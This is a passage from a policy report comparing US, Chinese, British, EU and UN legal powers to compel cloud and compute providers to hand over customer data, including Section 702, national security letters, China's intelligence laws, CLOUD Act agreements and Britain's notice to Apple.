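The wording of the new definition covers many data-centre operators. These include landlords and single-customer operators that may fall outside the CLOUD Act, as long as their technicians can open the cabinets and reach servers that store communications.

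Goitein, a Brennan Center lawyer, told Congress that the government could now compel help from a "dizzying range" of American companies and organisations (Goitein, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden called the change "dramatic and terrifying".

Attorney General Merrick Garland (2024) called the change to the definition a technical amendment in response to the court's request for a legislative fix. In an accompanying letter, the Justice Department promised to use the definition only for the type of provider in the court case, to give Congress a classified list of the companies, and to report every six months on its use of the definition. Warner (2024), who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote in *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* that the committee understood the number of companies to be "extremely small". He also said the committee would work to narrow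 the definition in that year's intelligence bill.

The official text still had the broad wording in April 2026. Restore the Fourth's *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed but Remains Classified* criticised the proposed fix for defining the permitted type of provider by reference to a classified ruling, so the public still would not have known who was covered. Two Senate bills from 2026 would go further, one by narrowing the definition and the other by repealing the 2024 addition.

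The Justice Department is right that the change did not affect who can be targeted, a point overlooked by some who warned of spying on American churches and newsrooms. But the critics' main concern is who can be forced to help, and on that the department has only made a promise about how it will use a broad power. A later administration could abandon that promise without changing the law. Most of the department's reassurances also concern people in the United States, so they offer little to a customer in Accra.

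### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Congress could not agree on a long renewal and passed short extensions instead. On 11 June the House voted 218 to 198 against another extension, which would have lasted until 2 July, and the authority lapsed on 12 June. The Washington Times (2026) attributes the extension's defeat to concern about President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as acting Director of National Intelligence.

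Collection continues because the law lets existing orders and directives run until they expire. Lawmakers and congressional aides say the FISA court approved a one-year certification in March 2026. According to anoni.net, the Brennan Center calculates that the certification ends on 17 March 2027.

Providers have reason to worry about obeying directives under a law that Congress has allowed to expire. Some began refusing to comply when Section 702 nearly expired in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) finds that they would have a weak case for refusing now. The transition rules preserve the directives and the providers' protection from lawsuits, and the FISA court can still hold a company in contempt. In 2008, the same court ruled that directives under an expired predecessor of Section 702 remained enforceable.

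Unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate Title I order, based on probable cause, for each target once the certification ends. That requirement would protect most foreign customers of cloud companies far better than any rule now in Section 702.

In November the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the authority. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. Baratta reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) that supporters hoped to restore it through the annual defence authorisation bill before a new Democratic majority could reform it. Advocacy groups urged Congress to keep it out of that bill, according to *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (Common Dreams, 2026).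 Negotiators had not settled the matter as of 18 November, the latest information anoni.net had on 4 December.

The main proposed reform would require officials to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications, but not before collecting or searching foreigners' data.

### National security letters

A national security letter is a demand for records that the FBI can issue without a judge or grand jury. The records must be relevant to an investigation into international terrorism or foreign spying. Unlike Section 702, the letters can be used to seek records about Americans as well as foreigners. The FBI issued between 8,865 and 11,158 letters a year from 2023 to 2025, and a single letter can cover several accounts.

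Under section 2709 of Title 18, the FBI can send a letter to a communications company demanding a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records for calls. The section also mentions "electronic communication transactional records", and companies have disputed how much that term covers. The FBI cannot use the section to obtain the content of communications. Under other statutes, it can send letters to banks for financial records and to credit agencies for identifying information, so it may be able to learn who pays for computing power without contacting the cloud provider.

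Export-control officials can't issue these letters. But the FBI could use them to identify the person behind an account and trace the payments if it suspects that a foreign intelligence service is renting chips through a front company.

Section 2709 names communications companies but not companies that only sell storage or processing. A firm that rents out processors and offers no messaging could therefore argue that the section does not cover it. The FISA court's practice of assessing each service separately would support that argument, although the court was applying a different statute.

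Title V of FISA once gave the FBI a better way to get records of compute customers, by letting it ask the FISA court for "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation. For most investigations begun since March 2020, Title V covers only records from transport companies, hotels, physical storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. ODNI counted three Title V orders in 2025.

The FBI can also forbid a company that receives a national security letter from revealing that the letter exists. A senior FBI official must certify that disclosure could endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. Unlike in a criminal case, a judge reviews the ban only if the company objects, and the government must then justify the secrecy in court. The company can consult a lawyer, but it can't warn the customer while the ban lasts.

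### Data centres abroad

If an American company runs the data centre in Lagos itself, a national security letter probably covers its customer records there. The CLOUD Act's provision on data stored abroad applies to every disclosure duty in its chapter of the U.S. Code, and that chapter includes section 2709, which authorizes these letters.

Section 702 is less clear, because it contains no similar sentence about data abroad. Its limits depend on who the target is and where they are, not on where the server is. The Congressional Research Service describes the programme as collecting from communications systems inside the United States. A directive plainly covers a foreign target's files stored in Virginia. If the files are in Lagos, the government could argue that the company controls them from the United States and would hand them over in the United States. The company could reply with the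 territorial argument that won Microsoft its appeal in 2016. Congress has since legislated against that argument for criminal warrants, but not for Section 702. Any ruling on the point may be classified, so a customer can't safely assume that the Lagos server is out of reach.

If an independent Nigerian firm runs the data centre for the American company, that firm has access to the equipment under the wording of the 2024 definition, and it might also be the American company's "custodian" or "agent". But a firm with no presence in the United States could probably ignore a contempt order, so the government would do better to send the directive to the American company. If that company can log in to the machines remotely, its duty to give technical assistance could make the Nigerian firm's role almost irrelevant.

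The local firm offers somewhat more protection for account records. Section 2709 covers records in a company's "custody or possession" but does not mention "control". If only the Nigerian firm keeps the log-in records, the American company could argue that a national security letter does not require it to fetch them. That argument fails for any copies the American company already holds.

An American company's foreign subsidiary is a less clear case. The definition of who can receive directives does not list subsidiaries, but the separate definition of who is protected from lawsuits does, which suggests that Congress expected some of them to help with collection. The U.S. Code protects subsidiaries of the older kinds of provider but not subsidiaries of the kinds added in 2024. A data-centre landlord covered only by the 2024 wording would therefore have good reason to keep its foreign subsidiary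 out of any collection.

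## What Chinese law requires of companies, at home and abroad

If the company that rents out machines in Lagos had a Chinese parent instead of an American one, China's powers over it would come from security laws passed or revised since 2014. These laws require companies to help the police and the intelligence services, and the articles that create this duty do not mention a court. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty extends to a subsidiary in Nigeria, but that may not matter if officials can put pressure on the parent.

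### The National Intelligence Law

Most arguments about Chinese companies start from Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). It requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. Article 10 lets the intelligence agencies use whatever methods they need "at home and abroad". Article 14 allows them to require organisations and citizens to give "necessary support, assistance and cooperation".

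The law does not define cooperation, but Article 16 lets officers with the right papers question organisations and individuals, and inspect or take files. This power is broad enough to cover a cloud company's list of customers. Article 17 lets them requisition communications equipment and buildings, and install their own equipment if necessary.

These powers belong to the state security organs and to the intelligence branches of the police and the armed forces. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* notes that the law names no particular service. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called the obligations ill-defined and open-ended, and saw in them a move from defence to offence, from protecting the country against spies to the broader task of helping its own intelligence services collect information.

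Defenders of the law point to several clauses that limit it. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officers from exceeding their powers or leaking trade secrets and personal information, and Article 31 makes such abuses punishable. Article 27 lets anyone report an abuse and requires the authorities who receive the complaint to investigate promptly.

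These clauses give a company grounds to complain about an officer's conduct, but they do not set out when it may refuse a request. The law also has no procedure for asking a judge to cancel a request before the company hands over the file. The phrase "in accordance with the law" could mean that a company must provide only the help that another statute authorises. That reading would protect companies only if someone independent of the agencies could enforce it.

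The law's penalties apply to individuals, and it contains no fine for a company that refuses to cooperate. Under Article 28, an agency can recommend that an employer discipline anyone who obstructs intelligence work, and the police or state security can issue a warning or detain the person for up to 15 days. The person can be prosecuted if the obstruction amounts to a crime. Article 29 sets similar penalties for leaking secrets about intelligence work.

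### Three other laws

Article 35 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. Officials must first complete "strict approval formalities" set out in other state rules. A company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or roughly $7,000 to $74,000, and the managers responsible may each be fined up to 100,000 yuan. A large cloud company could easily afford this, so the fine alone can't explain why companies comply. The maximum fine is ten times higher for a company that gives data to a foreign court or police force without Beijing's approval.

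The Cybersecurity Law applies to "network operators", which include network owners and anyone who provides services over a network, so it covers cloud companies and chatbot providers. Article 30 requires them to give technical support to the police and state security for national security work and criminal investigations, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. A machine translation published by NIAID, an American medical research institute, lists refusal as an offence under Article 70, apparently with the same range of fines as under the Data Security Law.

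The current version of China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the amendment raised the maximum fine for operators of critical infrastructure from 1 million to 10 million yuan when a security failure has especially grave consequences. It also made foreigners liable for any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, whereas before they were liable only for harming its critical infrastructure. Neither change expanded the duty to help the police.

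The Cybersecurity Law also ensures that companies have records for officials to request. Companies that provide internet access, telephone lines or messaging must refuse service to anyone who withholds their real identity, and network operators must keep relevant logs for at least six months. Proton VPN can tell investigators that it has no logs to search, but a network operator in mainland China would break the law by keeping none.

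The most detailed powers are in the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). Under Article 26, state security officers can consult and obtain documents and data once the head of a city-level state security office approves, and the organisation holding them must cooperate. Article 25 lets officers examine electronic equipment with the same approval. Under Article 32, nobody may refuse to give officers information or evidence when they are investigating espionage.

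Officers must stay within the limits of their assignment and may use what they collect only for counter-espionage. But the 2023 revision defines espionage to include stealing, buying or illegally providing data "related to national security or interests". ODNI's *Safeguarding Our Future*, a 2023 warning to American companies, says that almost any document could fit because the law does not define these terms. An official could easily connect a list of who rents advanced chips to national security.

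### Whether the duties extend to foreign subsidiaries

A subsidiary in Lagos has a good argument that the duty to cooperate in two of these laws does not apply to it. The Cybersecurity Law governs networks "within the People's Republic of China", which CSET's translator says means the mainland, excluding Hong Kong and Macao. The Data Security Law likewise governs data handling on the mainland, but its second article, in DigiChina's *Translation*, also creates liability for handling data elsewhere in ways that harm China's security or its citizens' interests. Punishing harmful conduct is different from ordering a company in Nigeria to give officials access to its files.

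The National Intelligence Law has no such territorial clause. *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), a paper by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, concludes that the law could therefore apply to every company in a Chinese group, wherever it operates. The paper describes three ways this could happen.

The first depends on the word "organisation". A draft of the law listed the bodies it covered, such as state organs, enterprises and public institutions, but the final version replaced the list with this broad term. Mannheimer Swartling thinks the term could mean a whole corporate group. International law allows a state to regulate its own nationals abroad, and the firm argues that a company's nationality depends mainly on where its headquarters are. On this view, China could claim authority over the subsidiary because the group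 is headquartered in China.

The law also applies to citizens, again without a territorial limit, so a Chinese national who manages the data centre in Lagos would have a personal duty to help. Finally, the parent company is in China and plainly subject to the law, so intelligence officers could ask it to instruct the subsidiary to help, or ask it to replace the subsidiary's managers with Chinese citizens.

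The argument about "organisation" is the weakest. The lack of a territorial clause may mean that the drafters wanted the law to apply worldwide, or that they took the usual territorial limits for granted. A subsidiary with its own head office in Lagos could also argue that it is Nigerian by Mannheimer Swartling's own test. The firm relied on international law and an English version of the statute, and expressly did not interpret the statute under China's domestic legal system. Its argument about the parent company is stronger because it does not require China to claim jurisdiction over Nigeria.

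The firm reaches a different conclusion about a foreign group with a subsidiary in China. The subsidiary has to comply, but the parent does not, and the subsidiary has no power to give its parent orders. An American cloud company with an office in Shanghai would have to produce the records that office holds, but not its records in Virginia.

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, has argued for a narrow reading of Chinese law. In May 2018 it gave the US Federal Communications Commission a 37-page opinion from Zhong Lun, a Beijing law firm, while the commission was considering limits on purchases from suppliers it regarded as security risks. As Yang (2019) reported in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, the firm stated that Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China were not subject to the "territorial jurisdiction" of the National Intelligence Law. The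 firm also argued that no Chinese law lets officials demand a backdoor (a hidden way into a customer's equipment), and that businesses can rely on the clauses protecting their legitimate interests.

Huawei then had Clifford Chance, a London law firm, review the opinion. Clifford Chance called the analysis sound but said that it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. *Lawfare by proxy*, a critical article from the Czech China project Sinopsis, reports that Huawei's publicity in Poland nevertheless described the advice as independent. It also reports that one of the opinion's two authors belonged to the Communist Party, and that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk disbarment and prison. This is a reason not to count the opinion as independent evidence of what a Chinese lawyer would say freely, though it doesn't make the opinion wrong.

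Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, examined the opinion at length in *The Zhong Lun Declaration* (2019) and found it unconvincing. According to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*, he thought China could still force Huawei to build a backdoor. The opinion is weak on this point because it treats the lack of an express power to demand backdoors as evidence that officials cannot get one. Lester Ross, an American lawyer in Beijing, told Yang that this argument was "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate with intelligence work. Zhong Lun replied that the law does not compel "malicious activities", which would violate the constitution's protection of privacy.

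Academics disagreed. Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania submitted his own statement, which by Clarke's account largely supported Huawei. The Chinese government also took Huawei's side. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on February 18, 2019* (2019) records its official position that China asks its companies to obey local law abroad, and that privacy protections in other Chinese laws also apply to intelligence work.

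A promise to obey local law helps a customer only where local law forbids the disclosure. If Nigerian law allowed the subsidiary to send its billing records to its parent, the company could obey both governments. Carlsson (2025) also finds in the Swedish policy brief *Kinas underrättelselag* that several of China's security laws can apply outside its borders, including to the protection and sharing of information.

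No published Chinese court ruling settles the question, and the laws can be read either way. Huawei's position is much stronger for a locally staffed subsidiary whose data nobody in China can access than for a parent company that controls the data from China, where Chinese law clearly applies.

### Power over the parent and its staff

Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, called territoriality "a red herring" when Yang asked him about Huawei. He said a company that refuses the state will face consequences regardless of the law, because the Party has the final say.

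Jurisdiction over the subsidiary also matters less when someone in China can open its files. If the Lagos company keeps its customer records in a billing system at the parent's head office in Hangzhou, or if engineers there can log in to the Nigerian machines, officials can make their demand in Hangzhou without the staff in Lagos knowing. Wang Congwei, a Beijing lawyer, told Yang that Huawei "cannot refuse" when the authorities want data for national security or an investigation.

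If only staff at a Chinese company's Lagos subsidiary can open the customer files, the parent company in Hangzhou has to ask them for the files. In a similar case, American judges would consider whether the parent has legal or practical control over the subsidiary's data. Chinese intelligence law has no such published test, but a Chinese parent, like an American one, can appoint and dismiss its subsidiary's directors. A manager in Lagos could refuse on the ground that Nigerian law forbids the transfer, but might be dismissed for doing so.

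Officials can also put pressure on individuals. Article 33 of the Counter-Espionage Law lets the state security ministry stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if it thinks the person may harm national security or cause significant losses to national interests once abroad. Provincial offices can have the border authorities stop anyone suspected of espionage from leaving, whatever their nationality. A Chinese engineer who runs machines in Lagos therefore risks being barred from leaving China after a visit home, even if the Nigerian company is outside Chinese jurisdiction.

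American companies face some of this risk too. ODNI warns that the National Intelligence Law may force Chinese citizens who work for American firms in China to help the intelligence services. If an engineer in Beijing can open an American cloud company's worldwide customer database, the services might get records through that engineer, even though the law does not bind the American parent. In such a case, who has access and where they live matter more than the parent's nationality.

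### Evidence of access in practice

In the best-known case, a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison in 2005 after Yahoo, an American company, provided information about his emails. Yang found no public example of a company in China refusing such a request, except by leaving the country. A partner at a Chinese law firm, who asked not to be named, told her that China had no "litigation path" for a refusal. Zhong Lun's spokesperson said the absence of precedents was normal because such cases are rare.

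Evidence about data stored outside China is harder to find. In December 2022 ByteDance, the Chinese parent of the video app TikTok, admitted that employees had looked up journalists' TikTok data while trying to trace leaks. It dismissed four people, two of them in China. The employees were acting for the company, not the state, but the episode showed that ByteDance's staff could obtain and misuse data about people abroad.

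The most thorough public examination came from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises TikTok for the European Union. TikTok had kept European users' data on servers in the United States and Singapore, but employees in China could open some of it remotely, and European law treats such access as a transfer to China. A company that transfers data must verify that the data will receive protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. In May 2025 the commission fined TikTok €530 million, of which €485 million was for failing to do this and €45 million was for not disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy.

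In its own assessment of Chinese law, TikTok had found that the National Intelligence Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the laws on espionage and terrorism departed materially from European standards. The commission faulted TikTok for not addressing the access those laws might give Chinese authorities. It gave the company six months to bring its processing into compliance or suspend the transfers. TikTok said it would appeal.

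During the inquiry, TikTok said that it did not store European users' data on servers in China. In April 2025 it told the commission that it had discovered in February that some data had been stored there. The company said it had deleted the data, and the commission opened a second inquiry that July. TikTok may well have made an honest mistake, but until it corrected its account, outsiders were relying on wrong information about where the data was.

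The commission did not find that Chinese officials had obtained any European's data. TikTok said that officials had never asked for such data and that it had never given them any. European law requires the company to prove that a transfer is safe, so the fine shows only that TikTok could not prove this.

Nobody outside the Chinese state and the companies concerned knows how many requests officials make for data held abroad, or whether they have ever invoked Article 7 to get a foreign customer's records. It is also unknown outside those circles how often companies quietly refuse or persuade officials to accept less. A company's denial is weak evidence because Article 7 also requires secrecy, so a company that had received a request might give the same denial as one that had not.

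Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, accepts that public evidence can't show whether China deliberately uses its technology companies' expansion to collect foreign data. He thinks the answer matters less than it seems, because the state can demand the data at any time. This is a sound reason for caution about where to keep a list of AI customers, but the power's existence doesn't prove that officials have used it on any particular company.

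### The American and Chinese systems compared

The differences between Chinese and American law depend on the kind of American order, so comparing Chinese intelligence law with an American search warrant can be misleading.

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the demand? | Grand juries, courts and some agencies in ordinary investigations; for intelligence, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence under Section 702, and the FBI for national security letters | Police, state security and military intelligence agencies |
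| What threshold applies? | Relevance for a grand jury subpoena or national security letter; probable cause for a warrant; under Section 702, a foreigner abroad who is expected to have or communicate foreign intelligence | A need connected with intelligence, national security or a criminal investigation, with internal approval under some laws |
| Does a court review it first? | Yes for warrants and section 2703(d) orders; no for subpoenas and national security letters; under Section 702, the court approves categories and rules but not individual targets | The articles on cooperation do not require it |
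| Can the company contest it? | Yes, in court, although the grounds may be narrow | It can report abuses to the authorities; Yang found no public example of a company refusing and staying in China |
| What do outsiders learn? | Statutes, some court rulings and annual totals; companies publish counts, in broad ranges for intelligence demands | Statutes; no law requires disclosure of when officials obtain data |

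The US government maintains that the American and Chinese systems should not be treated as equivalent. Cory, a trade policy specialist, told the commission that American companies answer to warrants, subpoenas and court orders, subject to scrutiny by independent judges, elected officials and the press. In China, he said, no independent court can restrain the state and no transparency rule would reveal what it has obtained. The Cyberspace Administration, China's main internet regulator, is both a state agency and formally part of the Communist Party's central apparatus, so a company often can't tell whether it is dealing with a regulator's decision or a political instruction.

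The record supports much of this. Microsoft won its appeal over emails stored in Ireland, an unnamed company won a case against the government in the FISA court, and Congress has let Section 702 lapse. Nothing comparable has come to light in China.

However, Cory's list leaves out national security letters and Section 702, the American powers that look most like Chinese ones. Both let officials pick a customer without a judge's approval. China's Foreign Ministry makes a similar point, noting that the United States and its allies also have laws requiring organisations to cooperate with intelligence services.

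The distinction Washington draws is therefore less reassuring to a customer in Accra than to an American. The customer will probably never learn of an intelligence demand in either country, and the CLOUD Act's special motion wouldn't help in an ordinary criminal case. Unlike Americans, the customer also can't vote for the politicians who oversee these powers.

The American system still gives foreign customers some protection that the Chinese system does not, mostly through rights that belong to others. The provider can go to court, judges have sometimes ruled against the government, and published figures make a large increase in demands hard to hide. But this protection depends on the provider's willingness to spend money and goodwill on a foreign client, and it is weakest for the account records that would show who is renting the machines.

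## Orders from other governments and agreements that let them cross borders

Other governments order companies to produce records too. A Canadian court, for example, ordered the French cloud company OVH to hand over customer data stored abroad. But most of the largest providers are American, and US law forbids them to give content to a foreign government unless that government has an agreement with the United States. The CLOUD Act authorizes these executive agreements, and the United States has signed two, with Britain and Australia. The European Union has built its own system for orders between member states, and the United Nations has adopted a treaty that would widen cooperation much further.

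### What a partner country must accept

An executive agreement removes an American prohibition, so a company can comply with a foreign order without breaking US law, but it creates no new duty to comply. If British police order an American company to produce emails, any duty to obey and any penalty for refusing come from British law.

The Attorney General, with the Secretary of State's agreement, must first certify to Congress that the partner's law gives "robust" protection to privacy and civil liberties. The factors listed in the U.S. Code include fair trials, free expression, bans on torture and arbitrary detention, and oversight of the agencies that will use the data. No court can review the certification. Congress has 180 days to block a new agreement, and the Attorney General must review the certification every five years.

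Each order under an agreement must concern a serious crime, identify a specific person, account or device, and be based on "articulable and credible facts". A judge or other independent authority must be able to review the order, but that review can come as late as the proceedings to enforce it. By contrast, a judge must approve an American warrant for content before it is issued.

Rights groups objected to this difference when they urged Congress to reject the British agreement. Human Rights Watch (2019) published their letter, which asked for notice of requests, a standard at least as strict as probable cause, and a 30-day limit on wiretaps unless a judge extended them. Congress did not block the agreement.

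### The British and Australian agreements

The British agreement took effect in October 2022 and the Australian one in January 2024. Both define a serious crime as one with a maximum sentence of at least three years under the law of the country issuing the order. American export-control offences carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. A US prosecutor could therefore use the British agreement to investigate a foreign company suspected of renting restricted chips from a British provider.

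The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom* covers any company that lets the public store or process data, and any firm that does this work for such a company. These include sellers of computing power and many of the contractors who run their machines.

Under the agreement between the United States and Britain, British officials may not target American citizens, permanent residents or companies, or anyone in the United States. American officials may not target anyone in Britain, but they may target British citizens living elsewhere, such as in Lagos. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement Between the Governments of the U.S. and Australia* gives Australia better terms, protecting its citizens and permanent residents wherever they live.

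A customer in Accra has neither protection. If the customer is an individual, the country issuing the order must notify Ghana, unless it believes that notice would harm security, an investigation or human rights. Investigators could invoke those exceptions in almost any active case. Nigeria, which hosts the server, would receive no notice because the duty depends on the person's location, not the server's.

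An office in the issuing country must check each order and certify that it complies with the agreement. In Britain this is the Home Office's Investigatory Powers Unit, and in the United States it is the Office of International Affairs, which also handles treaty requests. A provider that thinks an order is improper can complain to the issuing government and then to the other government, which can declare that the agreement does not apply. Neither agreement gives customers a right to sue, and the governments may not take their own disputes to court.

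Some restrictions apply after the data is disclosed. American prosecutors need the partner government's permission to use the data as evidence in a death-penalty case. Australian prosecutors need the US government's permission to use it in cases that raise concerns about free speech, such as prosecutions for defamation or for unauthorised disclosures in journalism.

These limits apply only when a government invokes one of the agreements. Both agreements preserve each side's other powers, so American officials can still serve an ordinary warrant on Microsoft for the emails of someone in London.

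### Weaker rules for account records

Most of these safeguards do not apply to a request for subscriber information alone. This category closely matches the records American officials can get with a subpoena. Officials may seek this information for any crime, however minor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information for Providers Receiving Requests for Preservation of Data and Subscriber Information* explains that they can generally send such requests directly to the company, without a certificate or a check by the designated office.

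The British agreement's article on subscriber information requires requests to be "reasonable" and forbids using them to infringe free speech. It does not repeat the ban on targeting the other country's people or the rule that an order must identify a specific account. On the wording alone, British police could ask an American cloud company to identify an American customer, or to hand over the records of many customers at once. British law might still stop them, and US law would let the company refuse.

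In a letter attached to the British agreement, the two governments also name section 2709, the statute on national security letters, as a legal basis for American requests to British providers. The FBI could therefore seek a customer's identity from a British company without a judge's approval, though the request would have to relate to a crime.

### How Britain and the United States have used their agreement

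The Justice Department reported the first figures on the U.S.-U.K. agreement to Congress in November 2024. *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025) gives the totals for roughly the first two years, to October 2024. Salgado oversaw Google's responses to law enforcement for 13 years.

| | Requests | What officials sought |
|---|---|---|
| Britain to US providers | 20,142 | 20,105 under the Investigatory Powers Act, mostly live interception; 37 orders for stored data |
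| United States to British providers | 63 | Stored data in all but one |

The Canadian policy paper *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* presents the British total in one table as an annual figure, which doubles the true rate. It also describes this as access without individual judicial authorisation, which overstates the case because a British interception warrant normally needs approval from both a minister and a judicial commissioner. It correctly states that Britain has used the agreement mainly for surveillance of live communications.

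Congress had hoped that the agreements would reduce the backlog of treaty requests, but Britain kept sending them at the same rate as before. Nearly all of Britain's orders under its agreement were for American wiretaps, which investigators cannot get through treaty requests. Salgado points out that the agreement may have saved more work for British officials than for American ones, since 62 of the American requests could have gone through the treaty.

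Britain said the agreement contributed to 368 arrests and the seizure of 94 firearms in the first half of 2024. The report did not give the share of orders that produced anything useful, so these results do not show whether 20,000 orders were justified. American officials had trouble obtaining data because some British providers feared that disclosing it would break data protection law.

The figures probably omit most requests for subscriber information alone, since those do not have to go through the designated offices. They are therefore a poor measure of how often foreign police obtain the names and payment details of an American provider's customers.

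### Canada, the European Union and the Gulf

The United States opened talks with the EU in 2019 and resumed them in 2023. It began negotiating with Canada in 2022. *Written Testimony of Richard Salgado* (2025) urged Congress to see both negotiations completed. As of May 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* listed no signed agreement with either.

*Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* called in March 2026 for Canada to suspend its talks with the United States. Canada's Supreme Court has held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in data held by their service providers, while American law gives most account records no constitutional protection. An agreement like Britain's could therefore let American officials use a subpoena to get records that Canadian police could get only by meeting a stricter standard.

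This is a strong objection to copying the British terms, but suspending the talks would not protect Canadian data from American orders, because the CLOUD Act already covers data that American companies control in Canada. It would also leave Canada without the special motion that lets providers contest some orders for content on the basis of a partner country's law.

The Act provides for agreements with a "foreign government", and the Cross-Border Data Forum doubts that the EU as a whole qualifies as one. The Forum has suggested a common EU framework under which each member state would make its own agreement.

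The Justice Department's page lists no agreement or negotiations with any Gulf state, though early discussions could be taking place in private. The conditions on free expression and arbitrary detention would make a Gulf state difficult to certify, but no court can review the certification, so the main obstacle is political. For now, an Emirati or Saudi prosecutor who wants content from an American provider must normally ask the US government, though US law does not require this for account records.

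### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

Since August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation (Regulation 2023/1543) has let authorities in one EU country order a provider in another to produce stored data, wherever the provider keeps it. The regulation applies to companies that offer communications or data storage in the EU, even if their headquarters are elsewhere. Denmark does not take part. A companion directive requires each company to name an establishment or legal representative in the EU to receive orders, so a foreign provider cannot avoid them by having no European office.

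The Regulation covers data processing only where storage is a defining part of the service. A cloud company that stores customers' files plainly qualifies, and a chatbot that keeps conversation histories probably does. A company that rents out processors and keeps nothing after each job could argue that it does not qualify.

The provider has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency such as an imminent threat to life. It can face a fine of up to 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover if it refuses. The Regulation does not authorise live interception. Its safeguards depend on the kind of data:

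| | Subscriber data, and network addresses sought only to identify a user | Other traffic data, and content |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | Any crime | Crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and some listed offences involving terrorism, child abuse or computers |
| Who must issue or approve the order | A judge or prosecutor | A judge |
| Notice to the provider's EU country | None | Usually required, unless the crime and the suspect's residence are both in the issuing country |

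When the provider's country must be notified of an order, that country normally has ten days to refuse it. It can refuse to protect legal privilege or press freedom, to prevent a manifest breach of fundamental rights, or to avoid a second trial for the same offence. It can also refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, except for certain serious offences. Salgado has proposed a similar rule for the CLOUD Act, under which the US government would be notified of every foreign demand to an American provider and could object in some cases.

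That safeguard would do little to protect a compute customer's file under the European rules. A prosecutor in one member state can demand a customer's name, address and billing details from a company in another without notifying any authority in the second state. The order must still be necessary and proportionate, and the company can raise concerns about press freedom or legal privilege, but it would have to spot those problems from a form with little information about the case.

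A provider can also object that an order conflicts with the law of a country outside the EU. A court in the issuing state then weighs the interests of both countries and decides whether to uphold the order. An American company might raise this objection to an order for content, but it would have no such argument for subscriber data.

### Britain's secret notice to Apple

The British Home Office can secretly issue a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act. The notice requires a company to keep or create the ability to supply data when officials later ask for it, but does not itself require the company to hand over any records.

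Apple offers an optional iCloud feature called Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the encryption keys on users' devices. Apple therefore can't read those users' backups, even if a court orders it to. In February 2025, the *Washington Post* reported that Britain's Home Secretary had given Apple a notice in January demanding a general ability to read such material, including data from users outside Britain. Apple withdrew the feature from British customers in February and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases.

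The dispute also raised doubts about the executive agreement. Three months before the *Post* story, the Justice Department had certified that British law gave privacy "robust" protection. According to Stars and Stripes (2025), two Democrats in Congress asked the Attorney General to reconsider, arguing that the demand violated the agreement.

Under the CLOUD Act, an agreement may not require providers to be able to decrypt data. Britain could argue that its notice imposed this duty under British law, not under the agreement. That is a fair reading, but it leaves a large gap in the protection. As Salgado explains, once Apple could read the backups, Britain could use the agreement to collect them.

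In 2025 Britain limited its iCloud demand on Apple to British users, Constantin (2026) reports in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case that October. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group with its own case against the notices, made Apple's second challenge public in August 2026.

The government refused for almost two years to confirm that any notice existed, but on 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected that position and stated that the government had given Apple one. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports that the judges did not decide whether the notice was lawful. They expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027. The notice remains secret, so accounts of its scope depend on press reports. Users outside Britain could still turn on the feature as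 of 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

The government told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police, and that officials never get direct access to a company's systems. But Apple had designed the security feature to remove that ability. A production order affects the account it names, whereas this notice led Apple to withdraw the feature from every customer in Britain, whether or not they were suspected of a crime.

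### The UN Cybercrime Convention

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, and more than 70 states signed it, including China, Russia and Britain. The United States did not sign at the ceremony. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and signing alone does not bind a state to its procedures.

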